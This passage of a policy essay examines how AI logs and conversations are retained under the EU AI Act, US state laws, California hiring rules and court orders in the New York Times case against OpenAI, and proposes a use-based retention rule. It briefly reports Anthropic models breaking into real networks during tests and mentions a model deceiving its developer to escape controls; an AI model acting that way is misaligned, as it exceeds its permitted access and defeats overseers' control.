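These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force a week before that date, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter, but the rules that define a high-risk system are inside it, so Article 73 will probably have little effect until those rules apply.

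Many older systems will remain exempt. If a developer has lawfully sold one unit before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A developer that first sold a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore still sell it to new private customers in 2031 without the logging function that Article 12 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Since developers update AI products often, the size of the exemption will depend on which updates regulators consider significant.

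The amendment also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a new power to order a company to "retain all data and documents deemed to be necessary" for checking compliance. The power covers systems that the office supervises, mainly those built by the maker of the underlying general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms and search engines. The order resembles a litigation hold, except that the article does not require the office to suspect a breach first. It is unclear whether the office could use the order to make a company log something its system had never recorded, because the article mentions only retaining data.

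### The unfinished logging standard

Article 12 leaves most of the detail open, so developers will look to a technical standard. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a developer following it complies with the matching part of the Act. CEN, one of Europe's standards bodies, opened its draft logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), for comment on 28 May 2026. ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026) lists a 12-week ballot. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties begin. The related international standard from ISO/IEC has reached its final draft, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

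CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to save time by letting an AI standard skip its final vote if the earlier ballot succeeded. Comments from that ballot would then be left for the next version, so a weakness that reviewers noticed in the logging draft this summer could remain in the first edition.

The draft requires the developer to decide how much traceability suits the system's purpose. It defines traceability as the ability to verify from the logs that the system was working as sold and within its intended purpose. A hiring tool could meet that definition even if its logs don't show why it rejected a particular applicant.

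The draft's retention rule is stricter than the Act's. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the logs must be kept until someone can identify and attribute the harm. Harm includes interference with a person's fundamental rights, even if that person is unaware of it. Six months would often be too short under this rule, since a victim of discrimination may not learn of it for years. But the developer first judges which hazards exist and whether their harm is irreversible, so a developer that overlooks a hazard could choose a short period in good faith.

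The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event. For example, the log could record that a system's filter for malicious messages failed to run. In the earlier example of the leaked tax file, the investigator would know from such an entry which repair the accounting firm's agent needed.

### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke harmful outputs, and document the evaluations.

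The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, results and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release, and documents about serious incidents for at least five years. They must also keep track of key decisions about risk, which are among the records they otherwise have least reason to keep. However, they may store this information in different places across the company and compile it only if the AI Office asks.

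The code also discourages developers from keeping only scores. Their model reports to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. A developer that had discarded its transcripts could not supply these samples. Still, a few random samples would probably miss a rare event, such as a model breaking into a real network in one run out of many thousands.

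Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. In the amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union described such codes as having "limited legal effect". The Act still requires a developer that does not sign to document its tests. If the developer is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years.

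### Test summaries in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's equivalent, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and impose most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

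When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. New York and California require identical frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither law specifies how detailed a summary must be or requires the developer to keep the transcripts on which it is based.

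These reporting rules set a retention period only for redactions. A developer that blacks out part of a published document, for example to protect a trade secret, must keep the redacted text for five years. This duty does not cover a result that the developer left out of the summary, because there is nothing to redact.

New York's governor originally signed a stronger version of the RAISE Act. It required large developers to record and retain information on the specific tests and results they used to assess their models, according to JD Supra. The information had to be detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the testing, and developers had to keep it while the model was in use and for five more years. The same period applied to unredacted copies of safety protocols, according to the National Law Review. In 2026 New York replaced the whole text with a version closer to California's law.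 The final act also left out third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The replacement gave developers a single set of requirements for both states, but it removed the rule on testing records, which would have helped investigators more than any other American rule.

The final text from the New York State Senate lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty clause covers failing to publish or submit a document, making false statements, failing to report an incident and breaking one's own framework. It does not mention failing to keep redacted text. California's clause has a similar list, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. A developer could therefore be fined for discarding test transcripts only if it had promised in its framework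 to keep them.

US chemical rules require much more. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, companies that submit certain safety studies to the federal government must keep the raw data, not just a summary, for at least five or ten years, depending on the type of study.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments for AI. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Unless those standards specify which records a company must keep, an auditor may be able to examine only what the company chose to keep.

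### Hiring in California and unlabelled content in China

California has a longer retention period for automated employment decisions. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years. This includes data used in or resulting from a decision, and data used to adapt the system to a particular employer. The four years run from the creation of the record or the decision about the worker, whichever is later.

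The rule covers records that the employer has created or received. If a hiring tool stores each applicant's score and the answers behind it, the employer must keep both, but it does not have to produce an explanation for the score if the tool never saved one.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, impose a narrower record-keeping duty. A service must normally label what its AI produces, but it may supply content without a visible label to a user who asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The service must then keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months. These logs can help the authorities trace a deepfake to a person, but they are much less useful for holding the service itself to account. A retention duty can therefore be used to surveil users as easily as to scrutinise companies.

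The table compares the main rules. It leaves out California's requirement that police keep the first drafts of AI-written reports.

| Rule and who it binds | Record | Minimum period | Create or only keep? | Who may see it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: developers of high-risk systems | Logs under their control | Six months | Build the logging function and keep its logs | Regulators, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for smaller firms) |
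| AI Act: deployers of high-risk systems | Logs under their control | Six months | Only keep | Regulators | The same |
| AI Act: developers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, including test logs | Ten years | Create and keep | Regulators | The same |
| EU code of practice: developers that sign | Descriptions and results of evaluations; incident documents | Ten years; five for incidents | Create and keep | AI Office | None under the code; €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the Act |
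| SB 53 and RAISE Act: large developers | Summaries of risk assessments; redacted text | None for summaries; five years for redacted text | Create summaries; only keep redacted text | The public sees most summaries; redacted text stays private unless the state obtains it | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million, in New York |
| California employment rules: employers | Data from automated decisions | Four years | Only keep | The state's Civil Rights Department; parties to a lawsuit | No fixed fine |
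| China's labelling rules: AI services | Logs of who received unlabelled content | Six months | Create and keep | Regulators | Set by other laws |

### Logs with little in them

A company could comply with several of these rules and still leave an investigator with very little information, most simply by logging few details. Flux Point Studios, a software company, advises developers to log what the three purposes in Article 12 require and "no more", and to replace names with codes where possible. This is reasonable privacy advice, but a developer could also follow it to avoid scrutiny.

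Suppose a hiring tool records that version 4.2 received application 8817 at 10:05, gave it a score of 61 and rejected it. A regulator could confirm that the approved version was running and count its rejections. Without the application or the factors behind the score, nobody could tell whether the tool had penalised an employment gap caused by maternity leave. It is unclear whether such a log satisfies Article 12, and the final standard may not settle the question, since it would let the developer choose the level of traceability.

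The amended Act also lets smaller companies supply the technical documentation in a simplified form, which saves them money but may leave out details that matter after an accident. A developer whose system has a use on the Annex III list can avoid most of the duties by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, but it must document that conclusion and register the system. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so it probably does not cover most hiring tools.

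### Logs that someone else holds

The phrase "under their control" fairly excuses a company that has no access to a log, but it also lets companies arrange their contracts so that neither party with a duty to keep the log holds it. For example, a deployer might use a hiring tool through the developer's website and receive only the scores. If the developer runs the tool on another firm's model, the details of each exchange may exist only on that firm's servers and be deleted immediately under a zero-data-retention agreement.

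Article 25(4) of the amended Act requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer needs to comply, and either side can now be fined for failing to do so. But Article 19 requires the developer to keep only the logs it controls. If the contract gives the developer no control over a supplier's logs, the developer could argue that it doesn't need them to comply. A regulator could answer that a system fails Article 12 if its important events aren't recorded anywhere. The regulator's reading is the better one, but no court has tested it.

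### Use and testing inside a company

The AI Act covers a company that builds a high-risk system for its own use, such as a bank that writes its own software for assessing loans. However, it does not list software development or AI research as high-risk uses, and it exempts most research and testing done before a system goes on sale. A developer whose agents write its code and run its experiments therefore has no duty under Article 19 to keep the agents' activity logs.

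California and New York do cover internal use, but again through summaries. Every three months, large developers must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials could learn that a developer considered its agents safe without being able to see what the agents had done.

Anthropic found its models' break-ins in full test transcripts that none of these rules clearly required it to keep. The EU code calls for descriptions, results and samples, the state laws call for summaries, and the test logs in Annex IV are for high-risk systems.

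The state laws probably would not have required a report of those break-ins either. Most of New York's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category applies only when a model deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

### Tests that nobody ran

The EU rules offer some protection against deliberate ignorance, because developers must test high-risk systems before selling them and must evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. But developers still have considerable freedom to choose which tests to run and how thoroughly to look for problems.

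California and New York give developers more freedom. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, and follow it, but neither law prescribes a particular test. The developer must also publish summaries of the assessments it carries out, so if it leaves a test out of its framework, it has no result to summarise. This creates the incentive that Polinsky and Shavell identified, to learn less when one must disclose what one learns. But the framework is public, so outside experts can at least notice and criticise an obvious omission.

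Under California's employment regulations, when a worker claims that an automated system discriminated, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. A lack of testing is also relevant evidence, so an employer that avoided testing cannot assume that ignorance will help its defence. The regulations do not specify how much weight the lack of testing should carry.

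### Records deleted before anyone looks

Six months is short compared with the time problems take to emerge. A six-month retention period would not have preserved the January transcript that Anthropic found in August.

Discrimination can take longer to notice, because a pattern appears only when many applicants compare results. Suppose a hiring tool rejects a woman on 10 January 2028, and in October a journalist reports that the tool gives mothers lower scores. In the EU, the employer could lawfully have deleted the log on 10 July, unless another law or the final standard required a longer period. In California, the employer would have to keep any data it had until January 2032.

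Under the amended Act, the AI Office can fine a company for up to five years after a breach ends, but the logs that would prove the breach may last only six months. After that, the office would have to rely on the technical documentation, which the developer keeps for ten years. This documentation describes how the developer designed and tested the system, but not what the system did to a particular person. A retention order can preserve the logs only if the office issues it before the company deletes them.

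## What harm does keeping AI conversations do?

Longer retention periods would give a rejected job applicant more time to discover discrimination. Applying the same periods to ordinary chatbots would also preserve what hundreds of millions of people had asked about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Much of that text could hurt the person who wrote it, even though very little of it would ever help an investigator.

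### What people tell chatbots

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a court brief that May, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that people also give ChatGPT their income and expenses to plan a budget, and details of their relationships to write wedding vows.

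People reveal personal details during routine tasks too. For their 2024 study *Trust No Bot*, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues examined real conversations with OpenAI's models and found identifying information in 48 per cent of translation requests and 16 per cent of requests to edit code. Someone who pastes in a letter for translation may also expose its sender, who never agreed to use a chatbot. Software that searches for names and addresses can miss other sensitive matters, such as drug use.

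If use is steady, a developer that keeps chats for five years has about 60 times as many for a thief to steal as one that deletes them after 30 days. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had left a database containing more than a million log entries, including users' chats, open to the internet.

Courts and police can also demand stored chats. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, held that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his own criminal case. The defendant had used Claude much as he might have used a lawyer, and prosecutors could read the exchanges.

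Companies also find new uses for text they already hold. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI in most countries to choose which advertisements they see. Other companies sell the text. The same month, the security firm Koi reported that a free browser extension with more than six million users had been copying their chats with ChatGPT, Claude and other services and sharing them with a data broker. The case shows that such conversations have buyers, although shorter retention by the chatbots' developers would not have stopped the extension.

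### The order to keep deleted chats

The largest dispute over keeping AI conversations began as a copyright case. In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train AI models, and other news publishers later brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work.

In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pre-trial disputes in the case, to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. She refused "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise chats that users wanted deleted, as Wang (2025) recalled in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*. On 13 May she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order covered chats users had asked OpenAI to delete and data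 that privacy laws entitled them to have erased, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

OpenAI objected that users owned their conversations and should decide what happened to them. It compared the order to stopping every Gmail user from deleting email in case somebody had pasted in a newspaper article. OpenAI also said that, by the publishers' own estimate, at most 0.006 per cent of the data, or six conversations in every 100,000, might be relevant.

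The company suggested two narrower measures, both of which the publishers rejected. The first was to keep future chats from any account that the publishers could show had produced relevant output. This offered them little, since they could hardly identify such accounts without seeing the logs. The second was better. It would have let experts compare two anonymised random samples, one of chats the company normally kept and one that included chats it would normally delete, to test whether the deleted chats contained more copying than the rest.

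Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, upheld Wang's order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, Bloomberg Law reported. Some users probably do, but the order applied equally to those who delete a chat because it concerns a pregnancy test or a quarrel.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and business customers with zero data retention as exempt from the order. The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and other businesses that connected their software to OpenAI's models.

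OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to hold some data from April to September of that year. OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could open that data. It no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

### Twenty million conversations, then 88 million more

Keeping the chats exposed users to a future risk, and handing them over in the lawsuit let strangers read the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the *Times* demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million and agreed to start with 20 million after OpenAI offered to remove identifying details.

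In October OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million chats itself and supply only those involving the publishers' work, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). Far fewer users would have had their chats read, but the publishers would have had to trust their opponent's search, which might miss a close paraphrase. The publishers, writing to the court as the News Plaintiffs (2025), called the privacy concern "simply a pretext".

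On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she held in December that the company had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the data. Stein agreed on 5 January 2026. He considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phones the government had tapped, because users had given their text to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept it in the normal course of business. That reasoning is less convincing for chats that users tried to delete.

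Removing identifying details was hard to do well. The sample OpenAI supplied in December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, or almost 1,000 per conversation, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI produced a less heavily redacted version on 22 January, a week before evidence gathering ended.

In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. The logs dated from before the company added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They might therefore contain more copying than later chats. Wang told the two sides to agree on how to protect users' privacy.

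### Protecting privacy or destroying evidence?

In a motion on 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that it destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or held with history switched off, along with nearly all the logs from businesses' connections to its models. They also say that it compressed tens of billions of stored chats, on at least 24 occasions, so that nobody could search them.

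The motion alleges that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order. More than a million of the 20 million conversations chosen for the sample were gone before OpenAI produced it, and the company replaced them. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.

The publishers' lawyer Steven Lieberman accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence", as O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. OpenAI had described much of the same deletion as respecting its users' choices, and told the court in 2025 that it had not itself decided to "destroy" anything. OpenAI, in turn, says the *Times* secretly deleted evidence of its own staff's use of OpenAI's models.

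Some logs are missing because users deleted their chats, but OpenAI itself set the 30-day timer on business logs and decided to compress old conversations. Compression is the weakest part of the publishers' complaint about lost evidence, because compressed chats may still be recoverable. Deleting logs after an explicit order to keep them would be hardest to defend. In February 2026, Wang said it was still unresolved whether OpenAI had complied with that order.

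OpenAI had told the court that it had no means of searching its logs for particular articles. The publishers claim in their motion that it had built search tools and, by June 2023, had assembled the 78 million chats with identifying details removed. If that is right, OpenAI could have searched each month's logs, kept the few relevant chats and deleted the rest, and the order to keep everybody's chats might have been unnecessary.

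OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Wang appears not to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026.

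The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations, which they say underrepresents chats in which ChatGPT fetched news from the web. OpenAI relied on it anyway in October. Its expert had found 24 instances of word-for-word copying in the sample, or 1.2 per million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At the same rate, ten billion deleted chats would have contained about 12,000 instances, enough to matter in a copyright case. But to keep them all, a court would have had to order the preservation of all ten billion chats, nearly all of them irrelevant.

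### How text without names can identify its author

Wang's rulings relied partly on de-identification, the removal or replacement of details that could identify a person. OpenAI cast doubt on this method in its appeal, citing a 2010 article by the legal scholar Paul Ohm on the failure of anonymisation.

Removing names from a chat may not hide who wrote it, because ordinary facts can identify a person when combined. Suppose the writer lives in a city of 500,000 and mentions being a nurse, having twins and having moved from Portugal. Software that removes names would probably leave these facts in, because none of them looks like an identifier. If one resident in 100 is a nurse, one in 50 has twins and one in 100 came from Portugal, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of residents who fit all three is 500,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 50 ÷ 100, or one.

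Reporters did something similar by hand in 2006, after the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names. *The New York Times* traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches about her town, her relatives and her dog.

AI makes it quicker to identify people from anonymised conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI system had conducted with working people about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University then gave interviews with scientists to widely available language models that could search the web, and had them look for published research that matched what each scientist had described. Li reports in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) that the models linked six of 24 interviews to specific publications.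 Some of these matches pointed to a single person.

Simon Lermen and colleagues had more success with longer texts in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They removed direct identifiers from users' profiles on the technology forum Hacker News and asked an AI agent to work out who the users were. It correctly identified about two-thirds of them, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right.

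Both groups were easier targets than most ChatGPT users. Scientists publish under their own names, and the forum users had linked their accounts to their real identities, which let the researchers check the answers. A random sample of chats also contains little from any one person. But a chat can contain facts that people would not share in an interview or a public post, and a failure rate far below 25 per cent would still expose many people in a collection of 20 million chats. Sidhu and colleagues, who want better logs for investigating AI incidents, acknowledge that the privacy problem remains when organisations replace names with codes.

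For now, the court order and tight access controls probably protect the people in the 20 million chats better than the redactions do. But the order and access controls would do little to protect them if someone stole a copy.

### What EU law allows

The storage limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The regulation sets no maximum period. A developer could justify keeping chats for some weeks to catch abuse, but not indefinitely in case they become useful. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, though it may refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

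Truly anonymous data fall outside the GDPR. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that whether coded data count as personal for a recipient depends on whether that recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. As AI gets better at identifying authors, more "de-identified" chats are therefore likely to come under the regulation.

A law requiring developers to keep everyone's chats would also face a legal obstacle. Since 2014, the Court of Justice has repeatedly examined laws that made phone and internet companies keep data about customers' communications for the authorities.

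| Ruling | What the law required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | An EU directive: data on everyone's calls, messages and locations, for six months to two years | Invalid; it covered people with no link to crime and set too few limits on access |
| *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) | Similar national laws in Sweden and the UK | General retention unlawful, even to fight serious crime; targeted retention allowed |
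| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | French and Belgian laws | General retention allowed only against a serious, genuine threat to national security, for a limited time and with independent review |
| *SpaceNet* (2022) | A German law: ten weeks for most data, four for locations | Unlawful despite the short periods |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | French rules for tracing online copyright infringers by their internet addresses | Allowed, if companies store the addresses so that nobody can use them to build a picture of a person's private life |

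The laws that failed did so mainly because they covered everyone, including people there was no reason to suspect. Weak controls on who could see the data made this worse, and a short retention period did not fix the problem. The court has accepted retention that was limited to particular people or places, responded to a specific serious threat, or involved data that revealed little. It has also allowed authorities to order companies to quickly preserve existing data once an investigation begins.

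These rulings concerned phone and internet companies, so they do not settle how the court would rule on an AI retention law. The data in those cases showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In 2014 the court gave the lack of content as a reason why the directive, though invalid, had not destroyed the essence of the right to privacy. A law requiring developers to keep the text of everyone's chats would intrude much further. A duty to log a hiring system's decisions is easier to defend, because it covers one sensitive use and exists partly to protect the people in the log.

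### Does being logged change what people ask?

If users expect someone to read their chats, they may stop asking about the things that worry them most. The evidence for this comes mainly from other technologies.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance of the internet. Jonathon Penney studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism and found that it dropped suddenly after the news, then kept declining (*Chilling Effects*, 2016). Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches in 11 countries before and after the revelations and found that people searched less often for terms they might expect to get them into trouble with the US government. Both studies measured what people did instead of asking how they felt, but they could not observe individuals, and public interest in terrorism may have been changing for other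 reasons.

In a 2014 experiment that more closely resembled chatbot use, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Participants who believed a computer was running the interview were less afraid to disclose personal information, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was controlling it (*It's Only a Computer*). People may confide in chatbots because nobody seems to be listening. Reminding them that a lawyer might read the chat could make them less open, although the experiment tested the effect of a live listener, not a stored record.

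The preservation order against OpenAI would have been a good test of how chatbot users react, because the company publicised it widely in June 2025. ChatGPT's user numbers kept growing that summer, so the order evidently did not drive away large numbers of people, but user numbers don't show which questions people stopped asking. OpenAI gave the publishers figures on temporary chats from April to July 2025, which could show whether users turned to them after the news. The order covered temporary chats too, but many users may not have known that. The public version of the News Plaintiffs' motion redacts the figures.

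### Whose privacy?

The case against keeping chats is strongest for a private person who asks a chatbot about a lump they have found or a violent husband. Nobody has a general right to check that person's reasoning. But an official who asks a chatbot which clinic should get a grant is using public power, and the losing clinic has a legitimate interest in knowing how the official decided.

Courts have drawn similar distinctions. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the US Supreme Court let a police department read an officer's messages on a pager it had issued to him. A year later, in *FCC v. AT&T*, the Court held that companies have no "personal privacy" under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The GDPR also protects people, not companies. Companies can still have trade secrets, but those are more a reason to restrict who can read a record than a reason not to keep one.

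Employees keep some privacy at work. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. It did so partly because the company had not told him in advance how far its monitoring went. Employers should therefore tell staff that they log chatbot conversations, and staff should have somewhere else to ask about their own health.

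Wang's preservation order nearly reversed these priorities. It covered people using the free version of ChatGPT at home but exempted many business customers because they often control their own records. OpenAI therefore kept a teenager's deleted chats, while a corporation's could still be erased on schedule.

Work chats can also contain other people's private information. A caseworker who pastes a benefit claimant's medical letter into a chatbot has little reason to object if the department keeps the exchange, but the claimant has a much stronger reason. She may also be the person who most needs the record if the chatbot misread the letter and she lost her benefit as a result.

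## What retention rule would prevent deliberate gaps without keeping everything?

One rule could preserve the caseworker's chat that the benefit claimant needs and still let a teenager permanently delete a chat at home, if the duty to keep records depended on what people use AI for rather than which product they choose. No legislature appears to have passed such a rule as a whole, but most of its parts already exist in police law, aviation, medical research or software prototypes.

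### Which uses to cover

The rule would cover public employees' work; decisions that affect someone's job, home, credit, benefits or medical care; actions that an organisation's AI agent takes in the outside world; and developers' safety tests. It would not cover private individuals' chats.

The duty would fall on the organisation using the AI, because a provider can't tell a caseworker's chat from a private one without inspecting both. A caseworker who used her own account would have to copy the exchange into the department's system, as US federal officials must already do with work messages sent from personal accounts. The rule's narrow scope also makes it more likely to survive a legal challenge in Europe, where the Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws that required everyone's communications data to be retained.

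If the rule exempts private use and a private person's agent attacks a stranger's website, an investigator would have to depend on whatever records the developer had kept for its own reasons. Organisations might also claim that their software only advises a manager, so the rule should cover any AI output that someone relied on for a decision, even if a person made the final choice.

### Event data for every use, full text for some

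For every covered use, the organisation would keep event data: who used which version of a system, when and for what purpose, what the system did and who approved it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder that separates this data from the contents of an agent's work. For each action, it makes a short entry with the time, the tool and a digital fingerprint of the contents. The contents include the action the agent proposed, the safeguards that checked it, any human approval, the sources the agent had read and what the action changed. The recorder can encrypt the contents and store them separately.

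Event data can show that a safeguard never ran, but not why a hiring tool gave an applicant a low score. The organisation would therefore also keep the full text of AI answers used in consequential decisions, transcripts of safety tests, and records of agent runs in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as when the agent has access to a bank account. If an employee asked a chatbot to correct the grammar in a routine letter, the organisation would keep only the event data. Event data also need protection because they can reveal personal information, such as the fact that a fraud tool examined a particular claimant.

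Reasoning text is harder to require. Bindschaedler and colleagues left it out because it varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and because providers may forbid customers to log it. Ezell and colleagues still want developers and deployers to keep it. A developer testing its own model isn't bound by another provider's ban, so the rule could require developers to keep reasoning text from safety tests and ask deployers to keep only the reasoning text their product gives them.

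An agent's log should also preserve the model's random choices. An investigator can test whether a step caused an outcome by changing that step and rerunning everything after it, but the later steps may then come out differently by chance. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates this with an artificial four-step chain in which the first step has no influence and the second is decisive. If the later steps make new random choices, changing either step has the same average effect on the outcome. If the later steps reuse the original choices, the first step correctly shows no effect, but in about one run in ten the decisive step also appears to have none.

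### A short default that an incident extends

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete activity logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation is needed. Whether this works depends on how soon someone notices a problem.

Suppose the delay averages 120 days and follows an exponential distribution, so a problem that is still hidden is equally likely to come to light on any given day, however long it has been hidden. The share noticed within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−t/120). Because the 120-day average is an assumption, the table also shows results for a one-year average, which may be more accurate for discrimination.

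| Logs kept for | Share noticed in time, if the average delay is 120 days | Share noticed in time, if the average delay is 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 22% | 8% |
| 180 days | 78% | 39% |
| One year | 95% | 63% |
| Four years | Nearly 100% | 98% |

With the shorter delay, extending the retention period from 30 days to 180 adds 56 percentage points, while going from 180 days to a year adds only 17. Six months is therefore a reasonable default for agents' actions, whose effects tend to appear quickly. It is too short for decisions about people, which are better suited to a period like California's four years for automated hiring data. In either case, the organisation could keep event data longer than full text.

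An incident would stop deletion of the related records, such as those about the same person or from the same version of a system. A complaint from someone affected, an information request or a regulator's letter should count as an incident, because an organisation that alone decided what counted could wait for the records to expire. US aviation regulations in the eCFR similarly require an operator to keep recorder data for at least 60 days after a serious accident that ends a flight, or longer if investigators ask.

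Extending retention doesn't help if the default period ends before anyone knows the records matter. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway and flew over two waiting aircraft. Its cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and had overwritten the approach before the airline's managers learned how serious the incident was. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, asked in 2018 for 25-hour recorders. By January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more investigations hampered by overwriting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) required 25-hour recorders in new aircraft.

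### What a chain of hashes can reveal

A retention period achieves little if the organisation can quietly edit the log. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry contains the previous entry's fingerprint. A hash-chained log for the accounting firm's agent that leaked a tax file might look like this, with fingerprints shortened to two characters.

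| Entry | Event | Previous entry's fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the stranger's email | None | 7a |
| 2 | Opened the client's tax file | 7a | c4 |
| 3 | Sent a message to the stranger | c4 | 19 |
| 4 | Finished the summary | 19 | e2 |

If someone at the firm deletes entry 3, entry 4 still refers to entry 3's fingerprint, 19, but the entry now before it has fingerprint c4, so an auditor can see that something is missing. The firm could recalculate entry 4 to match, but that would change entry 4's own fingerprint from e2, and an outsider who had kept e2 would notice.

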